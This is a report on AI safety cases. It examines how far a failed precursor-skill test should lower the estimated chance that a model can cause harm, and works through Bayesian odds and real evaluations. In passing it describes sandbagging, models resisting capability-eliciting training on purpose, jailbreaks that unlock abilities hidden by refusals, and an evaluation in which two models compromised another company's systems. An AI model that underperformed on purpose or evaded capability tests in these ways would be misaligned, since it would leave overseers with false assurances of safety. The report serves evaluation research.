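# Near-necessary precursor skills: how far a failed test should lower the estimate that an AI model can do harm

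## Inability arguments, precursor skills and necessity

An inability argument is an argument that an AI model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause a given harm, even with every safeguard removed. To support one, developers usually test a precursor skill, a simpler skill they believe the harm requires, rather than having the model attempt the harm itself. If the model fails the test, they infer that it can't cause the harm. The strength of that inference depends on how close the skill is to being necessary for the harm and how reliably the test detects the skill.

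OpenAI made an inference of this sort in July 2026, when it released GPT-5.6, a family of three models, the strongest named Sol. The company grades hacking ability against two levels, High and Critical. A model is Critical if it can, without human help, write working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target given only a goal. (An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to attack it.) The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes supervised campaigns, lasting days, in which testers gave Sol a large computing budget and the source code of widely used, hardened software, including web browsers. Sol found credible memory errors and built parts of an attack, but it never produced a complete working exploit. OpenAI placed Sol at High, below Critical, and extended that conclusion to the two smaller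 models because they had done worse than Sol on easier tests.

One passage of the system card describes the testing as meant to "rule out" the Critical level, while another calls the result "evidence against" it, which is a weaker claim. OpenAI had cautioned in June that test thresholds cannot capture every way of using a model or combining it with other tools. Twelve days after the system card appeared, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that Sol and a more capable unreleased model had together compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal evaluation. Because the stronger model took part, the incident does not show that Sol alone was Critical, and OpenAI still listed Sol at High in August. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, did reach Critical, so the company can no longer make this inability argument about cybersecurity for its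 newest models.

### Safety cases and the six premises

An inability argument usually forms part of a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. The nuclear and aviation industries already use safety cases. The developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a board or a regulator decides. A safety case has four parts: the objectives, the arguments that the system meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. An objective might be that the yearly chance of the system causing an event with a thousand or more deaths stays below one in ten million. The system counts as unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it is safe.

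Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the available arguments into four kinds. The system may be unable to cause a catastrophe (inability), or safeguards may prevent it from doing so (control). It may be able to and yet reliably behave well (trustworthiness), or credible AI advisors may vouch for it (deference). They compare these to reasons why a robber will not steal a diamond, the reason from inability being that the robber is an infant. Their standard inability argument has six premises:

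1. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, has identified strategies by which users or the AI system could cause the unacceptable outcome if nothing restricted them.
2. The red team has designed "proxy tasks" such that a system unable to do the tasks is unable to carry out the strategies.
3. The system cannot do the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training aimed at those tasks.
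4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
5. The system will remain unable to do the tasks throughout its deployment, even as it learns or as people modify it.
6. The red team is roughly as good at finding harmful strategies as the users and the system would be.

The claim of necessity enters through the premise about proxy tasks. This report calls a proxy task a precursor test, meaning an evaluation that developers use to judge whether a model has a precursor skill. The skill and the test need separate names because the test can misjudge whether a model has the skill. Clymer and colleagues give examples that pair a harmful strategy with a proxy task. In one, the strategy is for an AI system to survive and copy itself across the internet at a profit, and the proxy task is to open an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, using a web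 browser. This is sensible to test, but a system that could not do it might still earn or steal money some other way. In another, the strategy is for terrorists to ask a chatbot for a bioweapon recipe, and the proxy task is to answer more than half of a set of relevant questions correctly. The link between task and strategy looks tighter here, but the argument's structure includes no measure of how much tighter.

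Developers rely on this reasoning far more often than they write it down. The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* observes that the argument is implicit whenever anyone uses capability tests to show that a system is safe. It adds that confidence in the argument should fall as scores approach the danger threshold. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) states the common premise that a model likely cannot do harm with a capability it has not shown in testing. Developers can easily drop the word "likely" when deciding whether to release a model. Even Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, who detailed the argument for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), acknowledge that they treat each claim as simply true once the evidence supports it.

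### Elicitation

A model can have a skill and fail to show it, so testers use prompting, tools, computing power and fine-tuning to bring out its best performance. This is called elicitation. The premises about fine-tuning amount to a claim that the testers did enough elicitation.

In 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone could download and alter it. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained the model as an expert attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars might, as they report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). The cyber training used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string. The team then tested the model on five simulated networks that require a long chain of steps, and it scored zero unless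 it received hints. Further elicitation methods added at most four percentage points on the capture-the-flag challenges. Wallace and colleagues call poor performance on such tests "a strong indicator that a model is missing key skills" necessary for autonomous attacks.

The same paper gives reasons not to read more into that carefully worded sentence. The training data contained no real-world examples of previously unknown flaws, and the tool set-ups were basic. In many of the failures, the model misjudged time limits, used its tools badly, or gave up on promising approaches too soon. A human partner or better software might correct some of these general errors without adding any knowledge of hacking. Clymer and colleagues list other ways fine-tuning can fail to reveal an ability. There may be too few demonstrations, or they may teach one method when the model could have succeeded by another.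 A sufficiently advanced system might even resist the training on purpose.

An inability argument also has to specify the threat task, which is the harmful task whose feasibility is in question. The description has to fix the actor, the tools, the time and the number of attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach a 75% success rate on professional-level challenges. An attacker who searches published code at home may be able to make that many attempts, but one who is trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably can't. The actor matters just as much. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the same model creates very different levels of risk in the hands of a novice, a trained expert and a state programme, since each starts with different resources. The assessment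 should therefore cover the whole system of model, tools and people that would attempt the threat task.

### Why developers test precursors

Testing the threat task directly would avoid the question of whether a precursor skill is necessary, but it is seldom possible. Researchers may not break into a working power grid to see whether a model can do it, and an experiment in which a model successfully helped to make a dangerous pathogen would produce that pathogen. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) therefore advises researchers to use ethically acceptable stand-ins, but warns that performance on these does not always predict real outcomes. CSIS similarly points out that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises.

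Cost is another obstacle. One trial that CSIS cites needed 153 participants to test whether mid-2025 models helped people complete a multistage laboratory procedure. It found no significant effect.

Some tasks are so hard that almost no model completes them, so a direct test doesn't show how close a model is to succeeding. Easier or partial tests show differences between models. NIST, the US standards agency, ran the open-weight model Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a test that gives credit for each stage in turning a known flaw into an attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for the best earlier open-weight model, but failed at the stage where the attacker can run any code. A test of that stage alone would have missed the progress. Clymer and colleagues recommend such graded testing to show a margin of safety, meaning that the model is still far from the dangerous capability.

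### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome never occurs without it, and sufficient if its presence guarantees the outcome. For example, a pulse is necessary for running a marathon but far from sufficient.

Precursor skills are rarely sufficient for the threat task, and an inability argument does not need them to be. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Writing a protocol is still not producing a virus, as the null result of the laboratory trial suggests. A pass on a precursor test thus leaves open whether the model can do the threat task. Developers hope that a failure settles the matter, and the reasoning behind that hope goes like this:

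- Every system that can do the threat task has the precursor skill.
- Every system that has the precursor skill passes the precursor test.
- This system failed the test.
- Therefore this system cannot do the threat task.

The logic is valid. If both general statements hold without exception, the failure is conclusive and there is nothing left to estimate. The opening statement is strict necessity: no system without the precursor skill can do the threat task. The statement about passing requires a test that never fails a system that has the skill. (A test that sometimes passes systems without the skill does no damage to this particular argument.)

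A single system that can do the threat task without the precursor skill is enough to show that the skill isn't strictly necessary. OpenAI's definition of Critical allows for such an exception. A model meets the second half of that definition by carrying out a novel attack on a well-defended target, and an intruder with a stolen password may not need a new exploit. Failure to write exploits is therefore good evidence about the first half of the definition but weaker evidence about the second, which may be one reason why OpenAI also used other evaluations. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes the same problem with the claim that a misaligned model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. It concludes that the claim was not established and points to historical disasters that required no stealth.

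Many precursor skills are more plausibly near-necessary: few systems able to do the threat task lack the skill, but not none.

The demand for a perfect test also fails, for the reasons already given about elicitation. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi observe in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* that current practice readily produces evidence that a model can do something but rarely produces rigorous evidence that it cannot. A single success proves that the model has the ability, but evaluators have to judge how much a run of failures shows.

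### Odds and conditional probability

Weighing a failed test takes two ideas from elementary probability, which an example from outside AI can introduce. If 100 people audition for a choir and 20 of them are good singers, the probability that a person picked at random is a good singer is 20%. Odds express the same fact by comparing the good singers with the others, as 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. Dividing the first number by the sum of both turns odds back into a probability, so 1 to 4 becomes 1/5. Odds and probability are nearly the same for rare things (a probability of 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999) but far apart for common ones (90% is 9 to 1).

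Now the choirmaster asks everyone to sing a line of written music at sight. Two of the 20 good singers fail, because they have always learned by ear. Of the 80 others, 60 fail. A conditional probability is a probability within a group that some known fact picks out, and the usual notation puts that fact after a vertical bar:

- P(fails | good singer) = 2/20 = 10%
- P(good singer | fails) = 2/62, or about 3%

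Both fractions have the same two people in the numerator but different groups in the denominator. Confusing the two fractions is one of the most common errors in reasoning about tests. A developer making an inability argument needs the second kind, the probability that a system can do the threat task given that it failed the test. Research on tests and elicitation mostly provides evidence about the first kind, how often capable systems fail.

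The choirmaster has another advantage because he heard all 100 people and could count the ones who can sing. No one has 100 AI systems already sorted by whether they can attack a power grid, so every figure in the AI version has to be an estimate, and some will be rough.

Clymer and colleagues say a safety case must show that the probability of catastrophe during deployment is below an acceptable limit, and they give 0.1% as an example. A capable model causes a catastrophe only if someone uses the capability and safeguards fail, but a developer whose safety case rests on inability alone cannot count on either of those conditions being unmet. Writing that the model "cannot" do the threat task sets the probability of capability at zero, which is justified only if the precursor skill is strictly necessary and the test is perfect. If the skill is only near-necessary and the test sometimes errs,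 the developer has to estimate how far a failure should lower that probability.

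## Stating the necessity claim and finding its exceptions

The claim that an attack needs skill X can't be tested until its terms are defined, because whoever makes the claim can reinterpret them to dismiss any counterexample. Suppose a developer says that an attack on a power company needs the ability to find software flaws. If a critic mentions an intruder who bought a password, the developer can reply that they meant a different kind of attack. If the critic mentions someone who looked up a known flaw in a public database, the developer can say that this counts as finding one.

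A testable version of the necessity claim specifies who attempts the threat task, with which tools, what counts as success, how many attempts they get, what level of the skill they supposedly need, and which test measures it. For the power company, the attacker might be a technical non-expert with the model, a laptop, a small budget and three months, who succeeds if any one of fifty attempts interrupts the company's control software. The claim would then be that few systems able to do this contain a model that can't find unreported flaws in industrial software, as measured by a score below 20% on a named set of exercises. The intruder with the bought password is clearly a counterexample to this version, and the remaining question is how common such intruders are.

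CSIS recommends that evaluators state the harmful outcome, the actor, the resources the actor already has and the bottleneck that the model weakens. Its list omits the number of attempts, which matters because an attacker may need a skill to succeed on the first try but not over fifty tries. The level of skill matters too. Nearly everyone who breaks into a network knows something about networks, but many intruders fall well short of expert knowledge. If the developer sets the level high, more models will fail the test, including more of those that can do harm, so each failure is weaker evidence that the model can't.

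The claim must also be clear about whose skill is necessary. A whole system of model, tools and people performs the threat task, while the precursor test usually examines the model alone. Below, a system counts as lacking the skill if its model lacks it, even if a person working with the model could supply it.

### The necessity link and the measurement link

A failed test is evidence that a system can't do the threat task because of two links. The necessity link is that systems that can do the task contain a model with the skill. The measurement link is that models with the skill pass the test. If either link breaks, a dangerous system can fail the test. A better test can repair the measurement link, but it doesn't help when attackers can do the task without the skill.

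A 2025 dispute about puzzles shows both links breaking. Researchers at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that reasoning models failed as puzzles grew larger, and some critics took this as proof that the models could not reason. In one puzzle, River Crossing, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs, but the researchers included such cases and counted them as failures. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested only solvable versions, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four. The measurement link was broken because failures on impossible versions were no evidence about the skill.

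In the other puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver must move a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight disks and 32,767 for fifteen. Models began to fail at about eight disks. Some defenders blamed the length of the answer, but when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time, Gemini still stumbled at around eight disks, so at least part of the weakness was real. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes a preliminary test in which several leading models, including Gemini 2.5, wrote a short program that prints the moves for fifteen disks, with very high accuracy. Being able to write out the moves is therefore not necessary for delivering them, because a model can write a program that does it.

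### How a capable system can lack the skill

Exceptions to the necessity link arise in three main ways.

*Another method avoids the skill.* The system reaches its goal in a way that doesn't require the skill from anyone. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* cites two cases against Google DeepMind's claim that severe harm requires expert stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, and in August 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases a single change went through an ordinary, privileged channel, and no one hid anything. The paper counts financial losses as severe from $1 billion, so only the CrowdStrike case qualifies, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain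 alone. Both cases were also accidents, so they show that one accepted change can do severe damage, but not how often a deliberately harmful one would get through.

*A person, a tool or a second model supplies the missing skill.* Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, broke questions about images and video into smaller steps and gave models the answers to some of those steps. On one question type with six steps, putting the correct answer to a single step in the prompt raised accuracy from 27% to 65%. The same answer would help the model just as much if it came from a search engine or an accomplice instead of a researcher.

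*Repeated attempts or surplus strength elsewhere compensate for the missing skill.* The system does the step badly and succeeds anyway. Someone who knows nothing about picking locks can open a four-digit bicycle lock by trying up to 10,000 combinations. This works only where failed attempts have little consequence and nobody is watching.

How likely these exceptions are depends on the actor. A skill that is near-necessary for a novice working alone with a chatbot may be one that an organisation can hire a contractor to provide.

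### How a model with the skill can fail the test

The measurement link also has weaknesses. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's case thought its test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked high-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in actual use. Four things can make a model look less able than it is.

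*The test demands something that the threat task does not.* In SWE-bench Verified, models fix real software bugs and hidden checks grade the fixes. One check looks for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the bug's description never mentions, so a working fix that uses another name fails. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that about a third of 138 audited problems had checks this strict, although experts had already screened the set for such faults. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later withdrew the recommendation after finding similar faults there. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases.

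*Elicitation is weak.* The model has the skill, but the testers' set-up doesn't bring it out. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of Gemini take turns at the Tower of Hanoi, the pair began to struggle at four disks. They made few illegal moves but shuffled the same disks back and forth endlessly. A single copy, working through the puzzle a few moves at a time, got roughly twice as far. A tester who tried only the pair would have greatly underestimated the model's limit.

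*The model can do the exercise but refuses or underperforms on purpose.* The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an April 2025 report on practice among the industry body's member AI developers, describes the ordinary case. A model with safety training declines questions that look dangerous. If a tester counts the refusals as wrong answers, the model will appear to lack an ability that a user could unlock with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the refusals. Some developers therefore keep a version with fewer restrictions for testing only. Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to rule out because the model's wrong answers look like honest mistakes.

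*A model can fail by chance.* A model that can do an exercise half the time has an even chance of failing a single trial. OpenAI chose the problems for its audit by running its o3 model 64 times on each, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation for a long run of failures. Repeated trials don't help with the other three faults. For example, a check that rejects valid answers will reject them in every trial.

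### Searching for exceptions

Developers writing a safety case have little incentive to look for counterexamples to it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes that colleagues who did not write the argument, and then outsiders, try to find gaps in it. It also suggests that the writers imagine the safety case has failed and ask what the most likely reason was. Its checklist includes a developer noticing that the proxy task first chosen is particularly difficult and replacing it with an easier one. This item is useful because a hard test produces failures that a developer could use to argue that the model is incapable.

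Experiments can reveal some exceptions. Hu and colleagues put the correct answer to a step, a wrong answer, or nothing into the prompt and observe how the final result changes. They compute two scores for each step. The S-score is the share of failures that disappear when the model receives the answer to that step alone. For the question type above, the failure rate was 73% and accuracy rose by 38 points, so the S-score is 0.38/0.73, or about 0.52. For the N-score, they supply the answers to every step, then remove one or replace it with a wrong answer. The score is the share of successes lost.

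Across twelve models, the step that models did worst on was rarely the one that most limited their performance. On the question types with many interlocking steps, supplying the most influential step produced 76% of the gain from supplying them all, while supplying the weakest step produced only 36%. A developer who picks the precursor skill by the model's lowest score could easily pick the wrong one. Hu and colleagues also found steps that they call "compensable levers". Supplying one of these alone corrected many failures, yet leaving it out barely lowered performance as long as the model had the answers to the rest.

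However, the N-score can't establish that a skill is dispensable. Withholding the answer to a step doesn't remove the model's ability to work it out, so a low score may only mean that the model didn't need the help. The S-score is more useful here. If a model fails a precursor test, testers can give it the missing answer and see whether it then completes a harmless version of the threat task. If it does, they have found an exception to the necessity claim for every actor who could supply the same answer.

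### The adequacy claim in the 2024 cyber template

The safety case template by Goemans and colleagues contains an unusually explicit necessity claim. The risk is that an AI system makes a technical non-expert as effective as a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier up, at attacking critical national infrastructure. The precursor tests are two suites of capture-the-flag exercises, one on finding software flaws and one on exploiting them. The template counts these tests as adequate if a score below the pass mark "in either task suite" implies that this risk can be set aside.

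The word "either" is ambiguous. It could mean that failing one suite is enough, which assumes that discovery and exploitation are each necessary on their own. That is hard to believe, because an attacker can exploit a flaw from a published list without discovering anything, or discover a flaw and pay someone else to write the exploit. It also doesn't fit well with the template's own description of the risk, which covers help with "discovering or exploiting" flaws. If help with exploitation alone is enough to do harm, a model can fail the discovery suite and still be dangerous. "Either" could also mean that the model has to fail both suites. The claim is then only that no dangerous system lacks both skills, which is much more plausible, though the bought password is still an exception.

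"Implies" is too strong on either reading. Goemans and colleagues define proxy tasks as tasks on which performance correlates with the high-level capability, and they accept a suite as adequate if it resembles the necessary steps of an attack or otherwise predicts success at them. Even a strong correlation leaves room for individual exceptions, so it can support at most a claim of near-necessity. For example, tall people tend to be better at basketball, but being short does not imply that someone can't play.

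The sentence also assumes that the tests measure the skill. The pass marks are based on how non-experts and apprentices would score with only internet search, and Goemans and colleagues concede that study volunteers may not share the motivation or constraints of real attackers. They treat weak elicitation and sandbagging under a separate claim, and note that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose exercises the system does badly on. They leave the claim that all relevant aspects of the proxy tasks have been covered as "an assumption unsupported by evidence".

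The template has another necessity claim earlier on, that developers need to evaluate at least the "easiest" attacks because a system that can't help with basic attacks is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. This reasoning is sensible for people, who generally learn the basics first, but less safe for language models. In the Tower of Hanoi example, the models that wrote a program for fifteen disks came from the same generation as models that had trouble writing out the moves for eight.

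The adequacy claim needs only a small change. It could say that if the model scores below the threshold on both suites after thorough elicitation, few systems built on it could raise a non-expert to apprentice level. This version can be wrong to different degrees, so a reviewer can ask how far off it is.

### Bottleneck assessments

The template follows a common practice that the Frontier Model Forum calls a bottleneck assessment, in which experts identify a capability whose absence currently keeps an actor from causing severe harm, and developers test whether the model provides it. For example, if experts think that poor laboratory technique holds back novices trying to make a biological weapon, the developer tests whether the model can talk a novice through laboratory procedures. The Forum holds that a developer can show the risk is low enough, before any safeguards are applied, by showing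 that the model lacks one or more of these capabilities. Developers often base the pass mark on the performance of human experts. If a novice using the model performs well below that level, the developer concludes that the bottleneck remains, on the stated assumption that such novices don't pose enough risk to matter.

There are good reasons to work this way. Question sets and short exercises are cheap enough to run on every new model and to repeat when better tools appear, whereas simulating a whole attack is too expensive to do each time. Many bottlenecks are also real. CSIS describes a 2026 study in which researchers used AI models to generate thousands of candidate genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300 and obtained 16 that worked. This was a striking result for AI, but it took expert researchers, specially trained models,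 DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening. The laboratory trial that found no significant benefit from mid-2025 models is further evidence that such bottlenecks are real. Experts who say that novices get stuck on hands-on work are drawing on a long record of this happening, and it would be unreasonable to ignore that record because someone can imagine an exception.

Still, that record mostly concerns people working without capable AI, and different actors can face different bottlenecks. The bacteriophage study is reassuring about novices but much less so about a well-equipped laboratory, which already has everything on the list except the genomes.

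The Forum admits that experts may specify the wrong bottleneck. Its example is thinking up novel biological threats, which it describes as an agreed bottleneck. A model could fail every test of this skill and still help an attacker in ways that no one evaluated. The Forum also warns that a model that fails with today's tools may pass with next year's, so it suggests treating results as valid only for a limited time.

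The most awkward exception arises when an attacker combines models. Developers usually test one model at a time, but an attacker could get ideas from a model that is good at ideas and bad at detail, then use a model with the opposite strengths to work them out. Each model would fail a test of the skill it lacks, but the pair would have both skills. This matters only when each model supplies what the other lacks, because a weak model adds nothing if the other could do the whole job alone. A developer can check for such pairs by listing the other models the attacker could use and repeating the test with those models available.

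Mistakes about models that fail a test matter more because they are less likely to be discovered. A model that fails one bottleneck test may be cleared on that basis, and then nobody has a reason to look again. A model that passes them all may be assessed further or given extra safeguards, so a mistake about it has a chance of being found.

### A completed claim sheet

The sheet below applies this to a harmless task. The loose claim is that deploying a web service requires being able to write a configuration file from memory. A configuration file is a text file that contains a server's settings.

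| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Actor | A hobbyist who has never run a server, working with the model |
| Tools | A rented server, internet access and the software's documentation |
| Success | A web page that strangers can load over an encrypted connection for 24 hours |
| Time and attempts | One afternoon, with as many attempts as fit into it |
| Skill and level | The model writes a working configuration file without looking anything up, at least four times out of five |
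| Test | Twenty written requests, no tools, one answer each; a script loads each file and checks that the page appears |
| Necessity claim | Few systems able to deploy the service contain a model without this skill |
| Exception: another method | A hosting platform generates the file automatically |
| Exception: outside supply | The hobbyist pastes in an example from the documentation, or a second model writes the file |
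| Exception: compensation | The model corrects a faulty file from the server's error messages until it works |
| Test harder than the need | The script accepts only one folder layout, though others work equally well |
| Weak elicitation | The requests don't give the software version |
| Refusal or sandbagging | The model declines because it suspects that the web address belongs to someone else |
| Chance | One missing semicolon spoils an otherwise correct answer |
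| Verdict | Not near-necessary: this hobbyist can use any of the three exceptions at little cost |
| Better claim | Few able systems contain a model that can't produce a working file in an afternoon with documentation and error messages to hand. The test must allow both. The hosting platform remains an exception. |

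## Turning a failed test into a revised probability

Suppose a developer has 1,000 systems that look alike before testing, and 200 of them can do the threat task. The prior, the probability that a system can do the task before its test result is considered, is 20%. All 1,000 take a precursor test, and 10 of the 200 able systems (5%) fail, as do 720 of the 800 unable ones (90%). Of the 730 systems that failed, 10 are able, so the posterior, the probability after a failed test, is 10/730, or about 1.4%.

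The calculation uses two rates. The miss rate, *m*, is the probability that a system able to do the threat task fails the precursor test (here 0.05). The baseline failure rate, *c*, is the probability that an unable system fails it (here 0.9). Before the test, the odds were 200 to 800. Among the systems that failed, they are 200 × *m* to 800 × *c*. The same step works for any starting numbers:

posterior odds = prior odds × *m*/*c*

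This rule is the odds form of Bayes' theorem. By the theorem, P(able | fails) = P(able) × P(fails | able) / P(fails), and P(unable | fails) = P(unable) × P(fails | unable) / P(fails). Dividing the first by the second cancels P(fails) and leaves the rule above. A failed test multiplies the odds that the system can do the threat task by *m*/*c*, which is called the likelihood ratio.

Doctors use the same rule for a negative test result. *Questioning the "SPIN and SNOUT" rule in clinical testing* (Baeyens, Serrien and colleagues, 2019) criticises the common belief that a negative result rules out a disease if the test seldom misses it. That belief is based only on *m*, but *c* matters too. One of the paper's examples is the O'Brien test for a type of shoulder injury. It misses 34% of people who have the injury and comes back negative for only 36% of people who don't. The likelihood ratio is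 0.34/0.36, or 0.94, so a negative result lowers a probability of 26% only to 25%. A failed precursor test is just as uninformative if able and unable systems fail it about equally often.

The ratio can even exceed 1, in which case a failure should raise the estimate. Bennett (2014), in *Process Tracing with Bayes*, notes that evidence that seems not to fit a theory can still make it more probable if it fits the alternatives even worse. With AI models, this could happen if developers train their strongest models most heavily to refuse dangerous-looking exercises and testers count the refusals as failures.

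### The most that one failure can show

Because *c* is a probability, it can't be more than 1, so *m*/*c* can't be less than *m*. A failed test therefore can't cut the odds by more than a factor of 1/*m*. If one able system in 20 fails, a failure divides the odds by at most 20, even if every unable system fails too. A probability that starts at 20% then can't fall below about 1.2%.

This limit is severe for a developer who needs a very low probability. Suppose one failed test has to lower the probability of capability from 20% to 0.1%, the example threshold from Clymer and colleagues. The odds then have to fall by a factor of about 250, so at most one in 250 capable systems can fail the test. That rate has to include failures from every exception to the necessity claim and every fault in the test.

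Bennett suggests using the formula in reverse to check whether someone's beliefs are consistent. A researcher who moves from 40% to 95% confidence in a theory has implicitly treated the evidence as 28 times more likely if the theory is true than if it is false. The researcher can then ask whether the evidence was that strong. Similarly, a developer whose estimate falls from 20% to 0.1% after one failed test has assumed, perhaps without noticing, a miss rate of 0.4% or less.

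If the precursor skill is strictly necessary and the test is perfect, *m* = 0 and the posterior is zero for any prior below 1. The adequacy claim by Goemans and colleagues uses the word "implies", which amounts to setting *m* to zero. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) takes a more gradual approach, in which evaluators convert each task result into a probability and combine these into a probability that the model has the dangerous capability. The likelihood ratio is one way to make that conversion.

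### Four worked examples

The first row below is the example already given. The others each change one or two of the inputs.

| Prior | *m* | *c* | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.056 | 1.4% |
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 5.3% |
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 9.1% |
| 60% | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.056 | 7.7% |

Raising the miss rate from one in 20 to one in five almost quadruples the posterior. The next section covers how developers can estimate *m*, but *c* also needs care, because "unable" includes many kinds of system. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, illustrate this problem with a murder case in which police find a suspect's glove at the scene. The probability of finding the glove if the suspect is innocent depends on who else might have committed the murder. If the only other plausible killer is a bitter ex-spouse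 with access to the suspect's clothes, the glove could easily be there. If the only alternative is a stranger, that is much less likely.

Systems that can't carry out the threat task range from feeble chatbots to systems that fall just short of it. Nearly all feeble chatbots fail a precursor test, so including them pushes *c* towards 1 and makes a failure look more informative. But nobody seriously thought those chatbots were dangerous, so *c* should be based on unable systems that resembled this one before the test. Perhaps only half of those fail, as in the row with *c* = 0.5. The prior also has to be based on systems that resembled this one before the test.

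The first and last rows have the same test and the same result, but raising the prior from 20% to 60% raises the posterior from 1.4% to 7.7%. With a prior of 95%, the posterior would be 51%. The same failure is therefore less reassuring as models become generally stronger. Baeyens and colleagues show the same effect for a test with *m* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.8. When a fifth of patients have the disease, 94% of those who test negative are free of it, but when four fifths have it, only 50% are.

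The failure in the last row lowers the estimate by 52 percentage points, compared with 19 in the first row. A developer could truthfully report that the test had greatly reduced the estimated risk, even if the remaining estimate was higher than the earlier model's after its own test.

### Choosing the prior

The prior should reflect what is known about the system apart from the failed test, and a related model is a sensible place to start. In September 2026 Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty", in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, that the model fell short of CB-2, the company's threshold for replacing the rare expertise needed to develop novel biological or chemical weapons. Three weeks later it reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 explains that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 on these evaluations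 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had counted against a finding that CB-2 had been reached.

A developer could use the older model's posterior as the newer model's prior, but should not then apply the full likelihood ratio again. Suppose the older model failed a test with *m* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.95, which lowered its probability from 20% to 5%. If the newer model also fails, applying the same ratio again gives about 1.1%. However, if the older model was able and failed because of a fault in the test, a close relative would probably fail for the same reason. The miss rate among able systems whose close relatives have failed might be 0.8. With that miss rate and *c* at 0.99, the new failure would lower the estimate only to about 4%.

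Fairfield and Charman's general rule is to judge how likely each new piece of evidence is in light of the evidence already used. If an informant tells a researcher a story in December, and the researcher then finds the same story in a newspaper from May, the article adds less than it seems to, since the informant may have read it.

A prior can also be based on a model's general capability. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a leaderboard of 421 model configurations and 12 benchmarks. Among the 96 configurations with a score on every benchmark, a single weighted combination of scores accounted for 79% of the variation. About half the variation in the leading factor was associated with release date, so a model's release date is a rough guide to its general capability.

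A developer can also use Zhu's method to keep the failed test out of the prior. For each of four benchmarks modelled on paid work, Zhu predicted the scores from the other eleven benchmarks, recalculating the general factors without the one being predicted. If a developer instead uses a ready-made index that includes the precursor test, the failure has already lowered the index, and applying the likelihood ratio counts the failure twice. Zhu's predictions for each work benchmark still used the other three. Similarly, a prior for a hacking test may include results from other hacking tests, but *m* and *c* must then be the failure rates among systems with similar results on those other tests.

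A general index also misses specialised strengths. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds that one capability score per model predicts benchmark results well, but that some models are strong at coding and weak at vision or mathematics. Zhu found that three factors predicted the work benchmarks slightly better than one, but slightly worse under a different family of prediction methods. The general factor may also be weakening. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that one component explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) describes an analysis by Krakauer in which that share fell from as much as 92% to about 64% as specialised reasoning models appeared. A middling general score is therefore a weaker reason for a low prior than it used to be. These studies all predict benchmark scores, so someone still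 has to judge what a given level of general capability means for the threat task.

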